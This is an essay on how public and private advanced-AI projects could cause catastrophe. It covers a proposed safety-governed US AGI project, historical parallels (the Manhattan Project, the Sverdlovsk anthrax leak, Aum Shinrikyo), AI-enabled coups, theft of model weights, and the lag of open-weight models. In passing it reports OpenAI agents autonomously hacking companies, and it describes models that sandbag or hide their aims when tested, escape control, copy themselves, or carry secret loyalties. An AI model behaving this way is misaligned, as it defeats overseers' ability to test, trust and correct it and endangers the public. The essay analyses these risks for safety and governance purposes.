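# Public and private projects as sources of risk from advanced AI, and the strategy of building safe AI first

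## What public and private AI projects are, and why the difference matters

An AI project can cause a catastrophe because its developers make mistakes or because they intend harm. Writers on the risks of advanced AI have worried about both possibilities since at least the 2000s, and about whether the developers will be governments, companies, or groups that answer to nobody. That worry led to a strategy based on the idea that if someone is going to build extremely powerful AI anyway, people with good intentions should build a safe version first. Whether this is wise depends on how different projects go wrong, how long it takes to make AI safe, and what rivals do in the meantime.

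In a *public project*, one or more governments own or direct an effort to build advanced AI. In a *private project*, a company, another non-state group or an individual owns and directs the effort. It doesn't matter who does the technical work. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War, was public because the army ran it under the president's command, even though university physicists did much of the thinking. A company that sells to the government, or in which the government holds a few shares, is still private as long as its own managers decide what it builds.

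Either kind of project may be trying to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all mental work. That term has become ambiguous in the United States because President Trump now uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* distinguishes the two uses in its coverage of a November 2026 post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", meaning machines that outdo the best humans in almost every field.

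*Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Misuse* is people doing serious harm with an AI system that obeys them. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, recounts how more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) autonomously hacked outside companies in July 2026. This looks like a small case of misalignment. If a criminal had ordered the same break-ins, they would have been misuse, though the victims might not have noticed the difference.

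A project's *lead* is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival, measured in time. Projects are in a *race* when each goes faster than it otherwise would because it fears a rival will finish first. A project has a *decisive strategic advantage* when it is so superior to all others that it can impose its will on them.

That last phrase comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it as an advantage large enough to allow complete world domination. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, introduced the idea to an online reading group, whose members disagreed about whether anyone has ever had such an advantage. One proposed the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, its army and most of its factories to Germany, so losing a few more cities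 might not have defeated it.

In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that AI would give anyone this kind of power unless capabilities jumped suddenly and caught the world off guard. He pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became a thousand times as productive. He also thought a dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets to force than to get away with plundering everyone else. If he is right, ownership matters a good deal, because a government that builds superintelligence already has an army, while a company would have to worry about being attacked by one.

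### Where the question comes from

The worry about honest error goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. Yudkowsky observed that few people would deliberately destroy the world, and he found the prospect of someone destroying it by mistake worrying for that reason. He pictured someone pushing a button in the firm belief that it does something quite different from what it does. AI researchers could end up in that position if they combined algorithms that work, without deeply understanding the whole system, and expected the result to be friendly anyway. He thought that not knowing how to build a friendly AI was survivable, as long as the researchers recognized that they didn't know how.

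The argument is more convincing about well-meaning people than about malicious ones. A malicious owner who wanted to rule the world would be dangerous even without wanting to destroy it. Even a few such people matter a lot if one small group can do the damage.

Yudkowsky also described a first-mover effect, in which the outcome for everybody depends on whichever AI first crosses some threshold of ability. If so, the problem is easier in one respect, because a single team has to get it right once and nobody has to persuade the whole world. It is also much harder, because that team gets only one attempt and has to make it before everyone with lower standards. The strategy of building safe AI first is based roughly on this idea.

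In his book, Bostrom expected states to try to nationalise any project on their soil that they believed was close to success, though he allowed that their intelligence agencies might fail to see it coming. He also worried that competition could make projects less cautious. *Superintelligence 28*, a later instalment of the same reading group, summarises the argument that if several projects are close to the goal and the first to arrive will gain a great deal, each may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Collaboration should slow development, let the teams share ideas about safety, and spread the gains more evenly. Bostrom suggested starting with a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

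Miles Brundage, who commented on that chapter for the group, thought its account was too simple. He wrote that AI was already in an arms race of the kind that market competition produces all the time, and that arms races can also come from state research for national security or from a mix of the two. He added that safety might not hurt a firm's performance at all, if customers reward it or if the most useful systems are those that work closely with people.

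Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, sorted the possible builders of AGI into state, corporate and rogue actors. They could imagine a state using AGI for good, for example if a government that would benefit from better international cooperation had an oracle, a system that answers questions but cannot act in the world. But with nationalism rising in many countries, they judged it neither realistic nor prudent to assume that AGI in any single state's possession would be good for humanity.

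They were only a little more hopeful about companies. Firms were already racing, and the advantage of being first would tempt some of them to compromise on safety. They illustrated this with the space shuttle Challenger, citing how far NASA's managers and engineers differed about the danger of continuing to fly. But NASA is a public agency, so the example suggests that an organisation can dismiss its own engineers' warnings even when it has no shareholders.

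Their rogue actors are individuals or groups with no national or corporate agenda who work unmonitored and may ignore safety or intend harm. "State" and "corporate" describe who owns a project, but "rogue" is partly a judgement about how its owners behave, so it helps to consider ownership and behaviour separately.

### Sorting projects by owner and by intention

A *careful project*, public or private, is one whose leaders want a good outcome for everyone and would give up some speed for safety. A *malicious project* is one whose leaders intend to use the AI to harm or dominate others. A project whose leaders wish nobody ill but will not slow down for anything is careless, and fits neither definition. Combining the two intentions with public or private ownership gives four types of project, each with at least one fairly concrete example.

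*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) offers a blueprint for a careful, single public project. Development would have to stop at certain thresholds of risk, and either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the developers would have to present a safety case, meaning a positive argument that going ahead is safe enough. A lack of bad news would not be sufficient. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse to let the project train a new model or give an existing one wider permissions. The design is attractive, but we can't learn from it how such a board would behave with a rival government six months behind.

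A malicious public project is one run by a hostile state. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues that the free world's survival against authoritarian powers is at stake in the race to AGI. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy describe how a belligerent government could use its AGI to work out the best way to wreck a rival's economy, or to spread code around the world that takes over or disrupts power grids and communication networks. The label "malicious" needs some care, because governments rarely call their own programmes aggressive, and a programme that one government describes as defensive may look malicious to another.

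In 2018, Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy described OpenAI as a non-profit company that a group of entrepreneurs had recently founded because they were concerned about safe AGI development. On that description, OpenAI is an example of the careful private project. But the founders' purpose doesn't show that the company would give up speed when doing so became expensive, and the hacking episode of July 2026 shows that their purpose doesn't guarantee good results either.

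The same two authors base their example of a malicious private project on WannaCry, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) that spread through Windows computers around the world in 2017. Investigators concluded that the people behind it were not well organised, but it still caused chaos. The two authors then imagine hackers releasing an AGI instead, out of political ideology or a desire for notoriety. Some hackers might do so merely out of curiosity, which would make them careless rather than malicious, but the authors think the consequences could still be catastrophic.

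### What the contrast shows and what it hides

A careful public project and a malicious private one could both cause a catastrophe, but for different reasons. A government might build superintelligence with good intentions, no profit motive and no wish to dominate anyone. If a catastrophe followed, either the system was misaligned or its owners misjudged what to ask of it. A terrorist group's AI could cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what it was told, because the group intends harm.

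Better methods for making AI do what its owner wants would help terrorists as well as a well-meaning government. The remedies for error and malice can also conflict. To prevent errors, people want time, testing and the freedom to stop, but guarding against malice can be a reason to hurry, because it means keeping the technology from people who would misuse it or having a defence ready before they get it.

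The separation is artificial. A malicious group could also lose control of its own AI, and might do so more easily than a government because it would probably skimp on testing. But the two cases let us examine each danger on its own, which is hard to do with any actual project.

The contrast leaves out hostile states and well-meaning firms. A hostile state combines bad intentions with money and military power. A well-meaning firm can make the same mistakes as a well-meaning government, and competitors and investors press it to hurry. Both look more likely than a gang of hackers to build the first superintelligence. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy admit that rogue actors might lack the resources, and reply only that it would be unwise to count on this. But a malicious project could also steal the technology instead of developing it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that favours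 deeper government involvement in securing the research, asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. That is the report's own estimate, and its case for more government involvement relies on it. Even if the probability were much lower, theft would still be a possible route for a malicious project.

### Who builds advanced AI in late 2026

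Private companies build the most capable systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The American government is involved with these firms in several ways but does not run them. It buys from them and funds them, and Novak, in a scathing November piece titled *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, assumes that they want to keep receiving "massive government contracts". It also works with them through the Genesis Mission, which joins 15 federal agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories to work on scientific problems, according to the government site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Townhall reports that several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing power to the mission. The government would like to oversee the companies too, and at the White House each developer agreed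 to let third-party evaluators work inside its laboratories. It may even become a part-owner, as Deutscher (2026) reported in June in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*. None of this yet amounts to a public project. When the Justice Department announced a task force to protect the technology from foreign actors and fraudsters, Attorney General Todd Blanche said that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators".

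The government says on the same site that America is in a race and intends to win it, so the pressure to hurry doesn't come only from the companies. Suppose a careful project is ahead, but its engineers are not sure their system is safe. They can stop to find out, which might take months or years. In that time, somebody who cares less about safety, or who means harm, may overtake them and build a more dangerous superintelligence. Or they can press on so that nobody worse arrives first, and risk accidentally causing the catastrophe they wanted to prevent. Their nearest rival may well consider itself the careful one and reason the same way about them.

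## How a well-intentioned public project could cause a catastrophe

A democratic government might decide that AGI is too dangerous to leave to companies and take over the work itself. Even a careful project could cause a catastrophe. Engineers in a hurry could make a mistake, and secrecy could hide it from people who would have caught it. Even if the system works perfectly, somebody worse could inherit or steal it.

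In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the American government has taken direct control of all AGI development, and asks how to make this less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the government should do this. She says the project should have four priorities but lists only three: to keep checking how hard it is to prevent misalignment, to stay able to abandon the rush to AGI, and to plan from the start for the world after AGI. To put these into practice, she proposes seven safety features: reporting channels, rules for pausing, an oversight board, auditors, a division that watches foreign projects and prepares for crises, research on how to verify that countries obey treaties, and limits on using AI to speed up AI research.

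### What a government gains by owning the project

One advantage of public ownership is legal authority. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and compel American companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that, read literally, the act would let the government monopolise the computing power that any other large AI project would need. That would come close to banning private AGI projects without nationalising any company, though Congress or the courts might block it.

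A government also doesn't need to make a profit. A company that pauses for six months may lose its customers, and Anthropic's safety policy at the time of the 2025 report allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single public project could set one standard for when to pause, with no domestic competitor to undercut it. It could also spend heavily on safety. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that the American bomb programme spent $15 million in the three years before it had serious political backing and $1.8 billion in the three years after. At its peak it employed one in every thousand Americans.

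A company that decides its own AI is too dangerous can lock it up, but it can't stop anyone else from building the same thing. A government can try to stop dangerous systems from spreading by restricting chips, sending inspectors and negotiating treaties. Hastings-Woodhouse wants one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories to develop ways to check whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty. One idea is to build the rules into the chips, so that they won't run without a licence or can't be joined into large clusters. Inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched, but computations leave no such physical trace, so the chips themselves might have to do the checking. Estimates of how long this would take range from about 18 months for a convincing prototype to several years for a system in use.

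A project with these powers could do a lot of good. It would also have few outside checks on its mistakes.

### A mistake on a deadline

A government would probably start such a project to get AGI before an adversary does, and somebody will have promised the president a date. As the date approaches, the engineers will quite likely be unable to tell from their tests whether their newest model is safe. A model that can distinguish a test from real use might deliberately underperform or hide what it is trying to do, so a dangerous model could get the same good results as a safe one. With a rival close behind, the engineers' superiors will want them to accept good results as evidence that the model is safe.

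The project could cause a catastrophe without releasing the model. It might first use the model internally to speed up its own research. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if the work goes thirty times faster, human supervisors may need to put in at least thirty times as many hours to keep up. They will probably check less of the work instead. If the model were misaligned, it would then be helping to design its successors with access to the project's computers, and if it escaped human control, there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

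The proposed safeguards are meant to make it easy to stop training. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up their computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of the listed dangerous abilities. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated person. That person would have no dealings with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to talk people out of stopping it. The staff member might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from higher up. Toyota similarly lets anyone on a production line pull a cord to stop it.

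A supermajority of the oversight board would have to accept a safety case before the main training, after it, before the model is used internally, and before access is widened. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with nuclear power, where designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

These are good rules and would catch many ordinary errors, but nobody yet knows how to make such a case for an AI far more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a watertight case may remain impossible even after engineers can train such a system. She concludes that the project will probably have to pause, though she doesn't know for how long. A government that created the project to win a race would have to accept an open-ended delay on the advice of its own board, and Congress could take back the authority it gave the board. The rules would therefore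 protect much less against pressure to win the race than against carelessness.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project had to consider whether it could kill everyone by mistake. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, the physicist Edward Teller's calculations suggested that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start runaway fusion in the atmosphere. He raised the concern with colleagues including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who headed the project's theoretical division.

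The question was whether the air would keep burning by itself once a bomb had heated it. When nitrogen nuclei fuse, they release energy that heats the surrounding air and could cause more fusion. But hot air also radiates energy, and if it loses energy faster than fusion supplies it, the reaction dies out. Three of the project's scientists wrote up the calculations in 1946, a year after the first test. They assumed that nitrogen was much more reactive than they had reason to believe, and that a bomb would have to heat a ball of air at least 57 metres in radius to keep the reaction going. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that, even with these assumptions, the scientists found that the losses always exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could produce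 them.

The best-known estimate of the risk, about three in a million, is much less reliable. Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, had called igniting the atmosphere "the ultimate catastrophe" and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk it. A published interview later reported him as saying that he would have stopped the tests if the chance had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculations came out slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find no basis for this. The 1946 analysis contains no probability and nothing from which to calculate one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up and that it was "far, far too large".

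Still, Compton never seems to have corrected the interview, so he may have thought that three in a million was about the most he could accept. Apparently none of the magazine's readers in 1959 objected. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk equals about 7,000 expected deaths, counting nobody born later. Kent worked out what risk society would tolerate if it treated global catastrophe as strictly as it treats radiation hazards. Even on assumptions that favour taking risks, he arrived at no more than about one chance in 10^15 per year, which makes Compton's limit about three billion times higher.

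To the project's credit, its scientists noticed that their work might destroy the world, calculated the risk during wartime and got the right answer. But the episode also shows that a handful of insiders in a state programme can end up deciding what risk to take with everybody's lives. At least one of those insiders had only a vague idea of what the risk was.

The Manhattan Project's check on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere doesn't show that an AI project would do as well. The physicists understood the forces between nuclei well enough to rule out the catastrophe even when they exaggerated every danger. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence will want. A superintelligence might also behave differently if it knew it was being tested, a problem the physicists didn't face with nitrogen. Even so, the 1946 report ended by admitting that its argument was complicated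 and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable. AI developers would be in roughly the same position, but with a much worse theory.

### Secrecy and the missing critics

A government that believes AGI will decide the balance of power will classify the research. There are good reasons to do so, but secrecy leaves fewer people able to point out mistakes. Ord describes how the American bomb programme overlooked for two years that a uranium bomb relying on slow neutrons wouldn't work, because the heat would blow the uranium apart before most of it could react. The British had to point out the error. They had sent a report on their latest work, but the head of the American committee filed it away without showing it to his scientists. A physicist from the British programme eventually flew over to find out why nobody had replied.

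In Ord's account, this looks more like bad management than the result of a secrecy rule. But in a classified project it would be even easier for one official to withhold a report, and few outsiders would know to ask about it. The Americans were lucky that another team was working on the same problem and wanted to help. Their mistake only delayed the bomb, whereas a mistake about safety could make an AI project go faster.

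An anthrax leak in the Soviet Union shows how secrecy can hide the cause of an accident. In April and May 1979, dozens of people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city. Satellite images and intercepted signals had revealed roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the facility, as well as a visit by the Soviet defence minister, according to the National Security Archive, a document collection at George Washington University.

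Independent scientists could not investigate on site until 1992, and by then the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructed the outbreak from gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews with families and an official list of the dead compiled for compensation. It documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. The compensation list had 68 names, but later tissue examination didn't support a diagnosis of anthrax for three of them, and the pathologists had recorded one unidentified man who was not on the list.

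They then worked out where 66 of the 77 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 km long that began at the military facility. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away. Five patients who lived and worked outside the strip had attended army reserve classes inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the line that day but rarely did so for the rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that spores had escaped from the facility on 2 April. The amount may have been as little as a few milligrams and was at most nearly a gram.

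They left open what caused the release. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system and realised it shortly afterwards. He also claimed that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That estimate looks much too high, because only 1 or 2 per cent of the daytime workers fell ill at a ceramics factory in the path of the cloud, and the same rate across a city of 1.2 million would give at most 24,000 cases.

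If Alibekov is right about the filter, the secrecy was probably worse than the accident. Among those who died, symptoms most often began nine or ten days after exposure, and doctors can treat anthrax if they start early. But the military didn't tell the local health authorities what they were dealing with, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* suggests that the health authorities might have saved more lives if they had known. Doctors confirmed anthrax in the laboratory only on 11 April. The authorities then spent effort confiscating uninspected meat, although they also gave out antibiotics and vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible.

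Sverdlovsk shows that a state can hide the cause of an accident from its own doctors while people are dying, and from everybody else for more than a decade. But the Soviet programme is a poor example of good intentions, and a dictatorship can hide an accident more easily than a democracy can. We also can't tell from this case how often secret programmes have accidents, since we only hear about the ones that come out. The outbreak ended by itself because anthrax doesn't pass from person to person, whereas a misaligned AI that had copied itself onto other computers would not stop by itself.

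To counter this, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several ways for bad news to reach people outside the laboratory. Urgent warnings would travel through a system like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959, which in its first year cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else present their case to a panel outside their chain of command. One team would work only on estimating the risk, and a separate team of auditors would look for flaws in the safety methods. A special inspector general might report to Congress and publish whatever wasn't sensitive.

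It would be unfair to call this window dressing.

An engineer with a specific worry could take it to a reporting channel, and someone would have to answer. But American agencies have sometimes retaliated against people who used such channels, even where the rules forbade it, and no court has settled whether whistleblower law protects them. Few people are expert in both auditing and AI, and everyone in the system would need a security clearance and would depend on the project for information and often for a job. The safeguard is moderately strong because it helps insiders who have already noticed a problem, but it can't replace review by an outsider who could notice what they all missed.

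### A change of hands

Even if the engineers get everything right and the system reliably does what its owner wants, the danger depends on who the owner is. The government that started the project may lose control of it at the next election, or a few officials may cancel the election to keep control themselves.

In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers had to follow orders and civil servants had to turn up for work, and quite a few coups failed because they didn't. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside the project could make a system secretly loyal to a person or group,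 so that it passed every test and served them later. Or a small group could keep exclusive access to an AI that was superhuman at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

A public project is particularly exposed to a seizure of power, because the same person may command both the project and the army. The founders' good intentions don't prevent this, because the founders can't choose their successors and a perfectly obedient AI system will also obey a usurper.

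Davidson and his co-authors want developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup whoever gives the order, to audit them for secret loyalties, and to give several institutions access to the most powerful ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, which would be difficult if a public project were the only supplier. Shared access seems the most useful of these measures, because someone with enough authority could have an AI retrained to remove its rule against helping with a coup, while courts, legislators and opposition parties with capable AI of their own would have a better chance of noticing the plot.

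Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves the concentration of power out of her report, though she includes an internal coup among the crises that the project should prepare for. She suggests responding with emergency shutdown or military intervention. Both could work early on, but they would be much less useful once AI systems ran a large part of the military, and a general who sent troops into the project to protect democracy might keep control of it. Her board would offer some protection if it were modeled on the agency that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. That agency's five members need the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to one party. But she would confine the board to technical safety, partly so that it doesn't become too powerful itself. It would therefore have no authority to act if a president used a technically safe system to stay in office.

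The protection against a seizure of power is therefore the weakest so far. It depends on setting up rival centres of power before anybody needs them, and a leader who has just acquired superintelligence has little reason to set them up.

### Theft

A rival could also steal the system without taking over the government. A trained AI consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone who copies them has copied the model. A single project with a country's best researchers and most capable AI would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services.

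The Manhattan Project was also a well-intentioned public project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes how spies gave the Soviet Union information about uranium enrichment and the design of the plutonium bomb. Most of them acted out of political conviction. The project needed talent too badly to be selective about whom it hired, several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies, and its leaders cared more about avoiding political oversight than about preventing espionage. Its secrecy was more effective against Congress than against the Soviet Union, which counts against the view that secrecy at least provides security.

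Stealing plans for the atomic bomb probably didn't save the Soviet Union much time, since it could have built one by itself within a few years. It also still needed uranium or plutonium, and Ord reports that separating uranium alone took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. The theft of an AI's weights might matter more, because the thief would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

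A public project would probably protect its model weights better than a private one. Situational Awareness warns that AGI companies in San Francisco and London protect their work so badly that, on the current course, they will in effect be China's leading AGI laboratories. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND Corporation research finding that, without government help, stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible. A public project could vet its staff, call on the intelligence services and cut its data centres off from outside networks. These measures would protect fairly well against hackers, but less well against a trusted employee motivated by a cause.

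If the defence fails, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes emergency diplomacy with whoever has the weights. That might work with a government that has something to lose, but a diplomat would probably have little to offer a terrorist group, and nobody can undo the theft. The project's board could still order a pause, but it would apply only to the project's own copy.

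## How a private project could cause one, through malice or through neglect

A malicious group that wants a powerful AI can train its own, steal somebody else's, or download one that a developer has given away. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers who test their models for misuse often don't specify which attackers they are worried about. It proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. For a group that wants an AI, infrastructure mostly means computing power. The group also needs secrecy, because the police can stop the project if they find out about it.

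### Training, stealing or downloading

Training looks expensive, though perhaps less so than people assume. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, roughly estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. The Chinese company Moonshot released that model for anyone to download in January 2026. If a data-centre chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for two dollars an hour, the training would take about four million chip-hours and cost about $8 million. Epoch AI's much more speculative estimate for Grok 4, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is 5 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $700 million on the same assumptions.

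Quite a few malicious people could find $8 million, but that covers only a successful final training run, not the failed experiments before it or the salaries of skilled researchers willing to work for a malicious group. The group would also have to rent nearly two thousand chips for three months without making their owner suspicious. The resulting model would be somewhat worse than those the leading companies already had, and the first superintelligence will probably cost far more to train than Kimi K2.5 did.

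The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls quickly. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored only about two points lower on Epoch AI's index of overall ability, although its training took perhaps one-eleventh as many operations. A patient group could eventually train a model that only a giant company can train today.

Theft avoids all this work. But a private group has no intelligence service, and companies are trying to build defences strong enough to stop one. The group might do better to look for a sympathetic employee, like those who spied on the Manhattan Project, since a cult or an extremist movement can attract people through its beliefs.

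The easiest route by far is to download a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can then copy such an *open-weight* model, run it on a private machine and retrain it. Zhang stresses that once the weights are published, the developer can't take the model back, watch what people do with it, or stop them from removing its safeguards. Those safeguards may be weak to begin with. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, helped with hacking tasks without objection in tests by British and American government institutes.

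A group that downloads its AI needs some chips, moderate skill and very little money, and it can work in private. It also has to wait for new capabilities, because the models it can download are behind the best ones.

### How far behind downloadable models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had grown slightly from around three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

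The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a corporate network that the researchers thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

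Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real attack would be harder. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about abilities other than hacking. Two closed models made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, and GLM-5.2 did not match it. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

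Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer, slightly longer estimate of the lag between open and closed models. It lists a result from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 scored as well on hacking as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Since Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, this doesn't show that the lag has grown.

All of these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on tests whose questions are private, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the gap is closer to eight months than four. However, private tests can overstate the gap, because the people who run them often rent open models from outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look worse than it is.

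A reasonable guess is that models given away freely lag the best ones by four months to a year. But the lag will stay that short only as long as somebody keeps giving good models away. A company that had just spent billions of dollars on a superintelligence might well keep it, and a government might forbid its release. So we can use the lag to estimate how soon a malicious group could get something like today's best models, but it is much less useful for estimating when such a group could get a superintelligence.

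### Aum Shinrikyo

In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the money, the people and the will to cause a catastrophe. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reconstructed its weapons programmes by interviewing and corresponding with its former leaders. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that research, summarises the results in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, controlled some two dozen properties there and had offices in three other countries. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers would survive a coming apocalypse. After the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election in 1990 and got hardly any votes, he decided to bring about the apocalypse himself. About a dozen members of his inner circle carried out the crimes. Ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, often apparently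 without knowing what the facilities were for.

Some of the cult's projects were absurd, such as searching Nikola Tesla's archive for an earthquake machine and buying land in Australia in the hope of finding uranium. Its biological programme was more serious, but it failed. The cult brewed perhaps 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain a deadly toxin. The liquid had no effect on mice, and a member who nearly drowned in a tank of it did not become ill. The cult still sprayed it from trucks around an airport, the parliament and two American naval bases, and nobody noticed. It then tried anthrax, but used a strain meant for vaccines, which apparently harmed no people, though it may have harmed some birds and pets.

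Lack of money doesn't explain the failures. The man in charge had done doctoral work on viruses but had little practice with bacteria. Danzig said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Secrecy made things worse because the cult was afraid to order from legitimate collections in case somebody traced the purchase. It apparently tried to steal anthrax from a laboratory, failed, and ended up with whatever a sympathiser could provide. It also dismantled its weapons facilities for a time because its leaders mistook arrests over a land purchase for the start of a police raid. Asahara eventually concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

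His chemists were more successful. They made sarin, a nerve agent, which the cult used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The police could perhaps have stopped the second attack. Neighbours had complained in 1993 about a stench and a jelly-like substance raining down from a cult building, but the police didn't test their samples until after the Tokyo attack.

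*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) presents the subway attack as the work of determined people with limited expertise, and argues that AI could help such people do much worse. Other evidence from history is less alarming. The cult had trained scientists, millions of dollars and years to work, yet its chemical weapons killed fewer people than some lone gunmen have killed in a single attack. The Islamic State had far more people and territory, but never got beyond crude chemical weapons.

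### Whether AI would have removed the obstacles

The cult lacked practical skill, so more information would not have been enough. Two leading members said that the cult knew it had a vaccine strain and planned to make it lethal through genetic engineering, which Bleek thinks was almost certainly beyond its abilities. It is unclear how much practical skill an AI can supply. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with the help of a leading AI model from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Only 5 to 7 per cent of each group completed the three core tasks, and the AI made no significant difference. Participants often said that YouTube had helped them most.

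But OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems that had seemed to require years of practice. Perhaps using such advice still takes a little training, in which case a group like Aum Shinrikyo would benefit more than the novices did. Both results also come from models that are old by late-2026 standards.

An AI might help with judgement as well. Aum Shinrikyo hopped between projects on the whims of its leader, Asahara, and persisted with things that plainly didn't work. Good advice could have corrected this, if Asahara had been willing to take it. Transformer also suggests that the sarin attack could have killed hundreds or even thousands if the cult had planned the release better.

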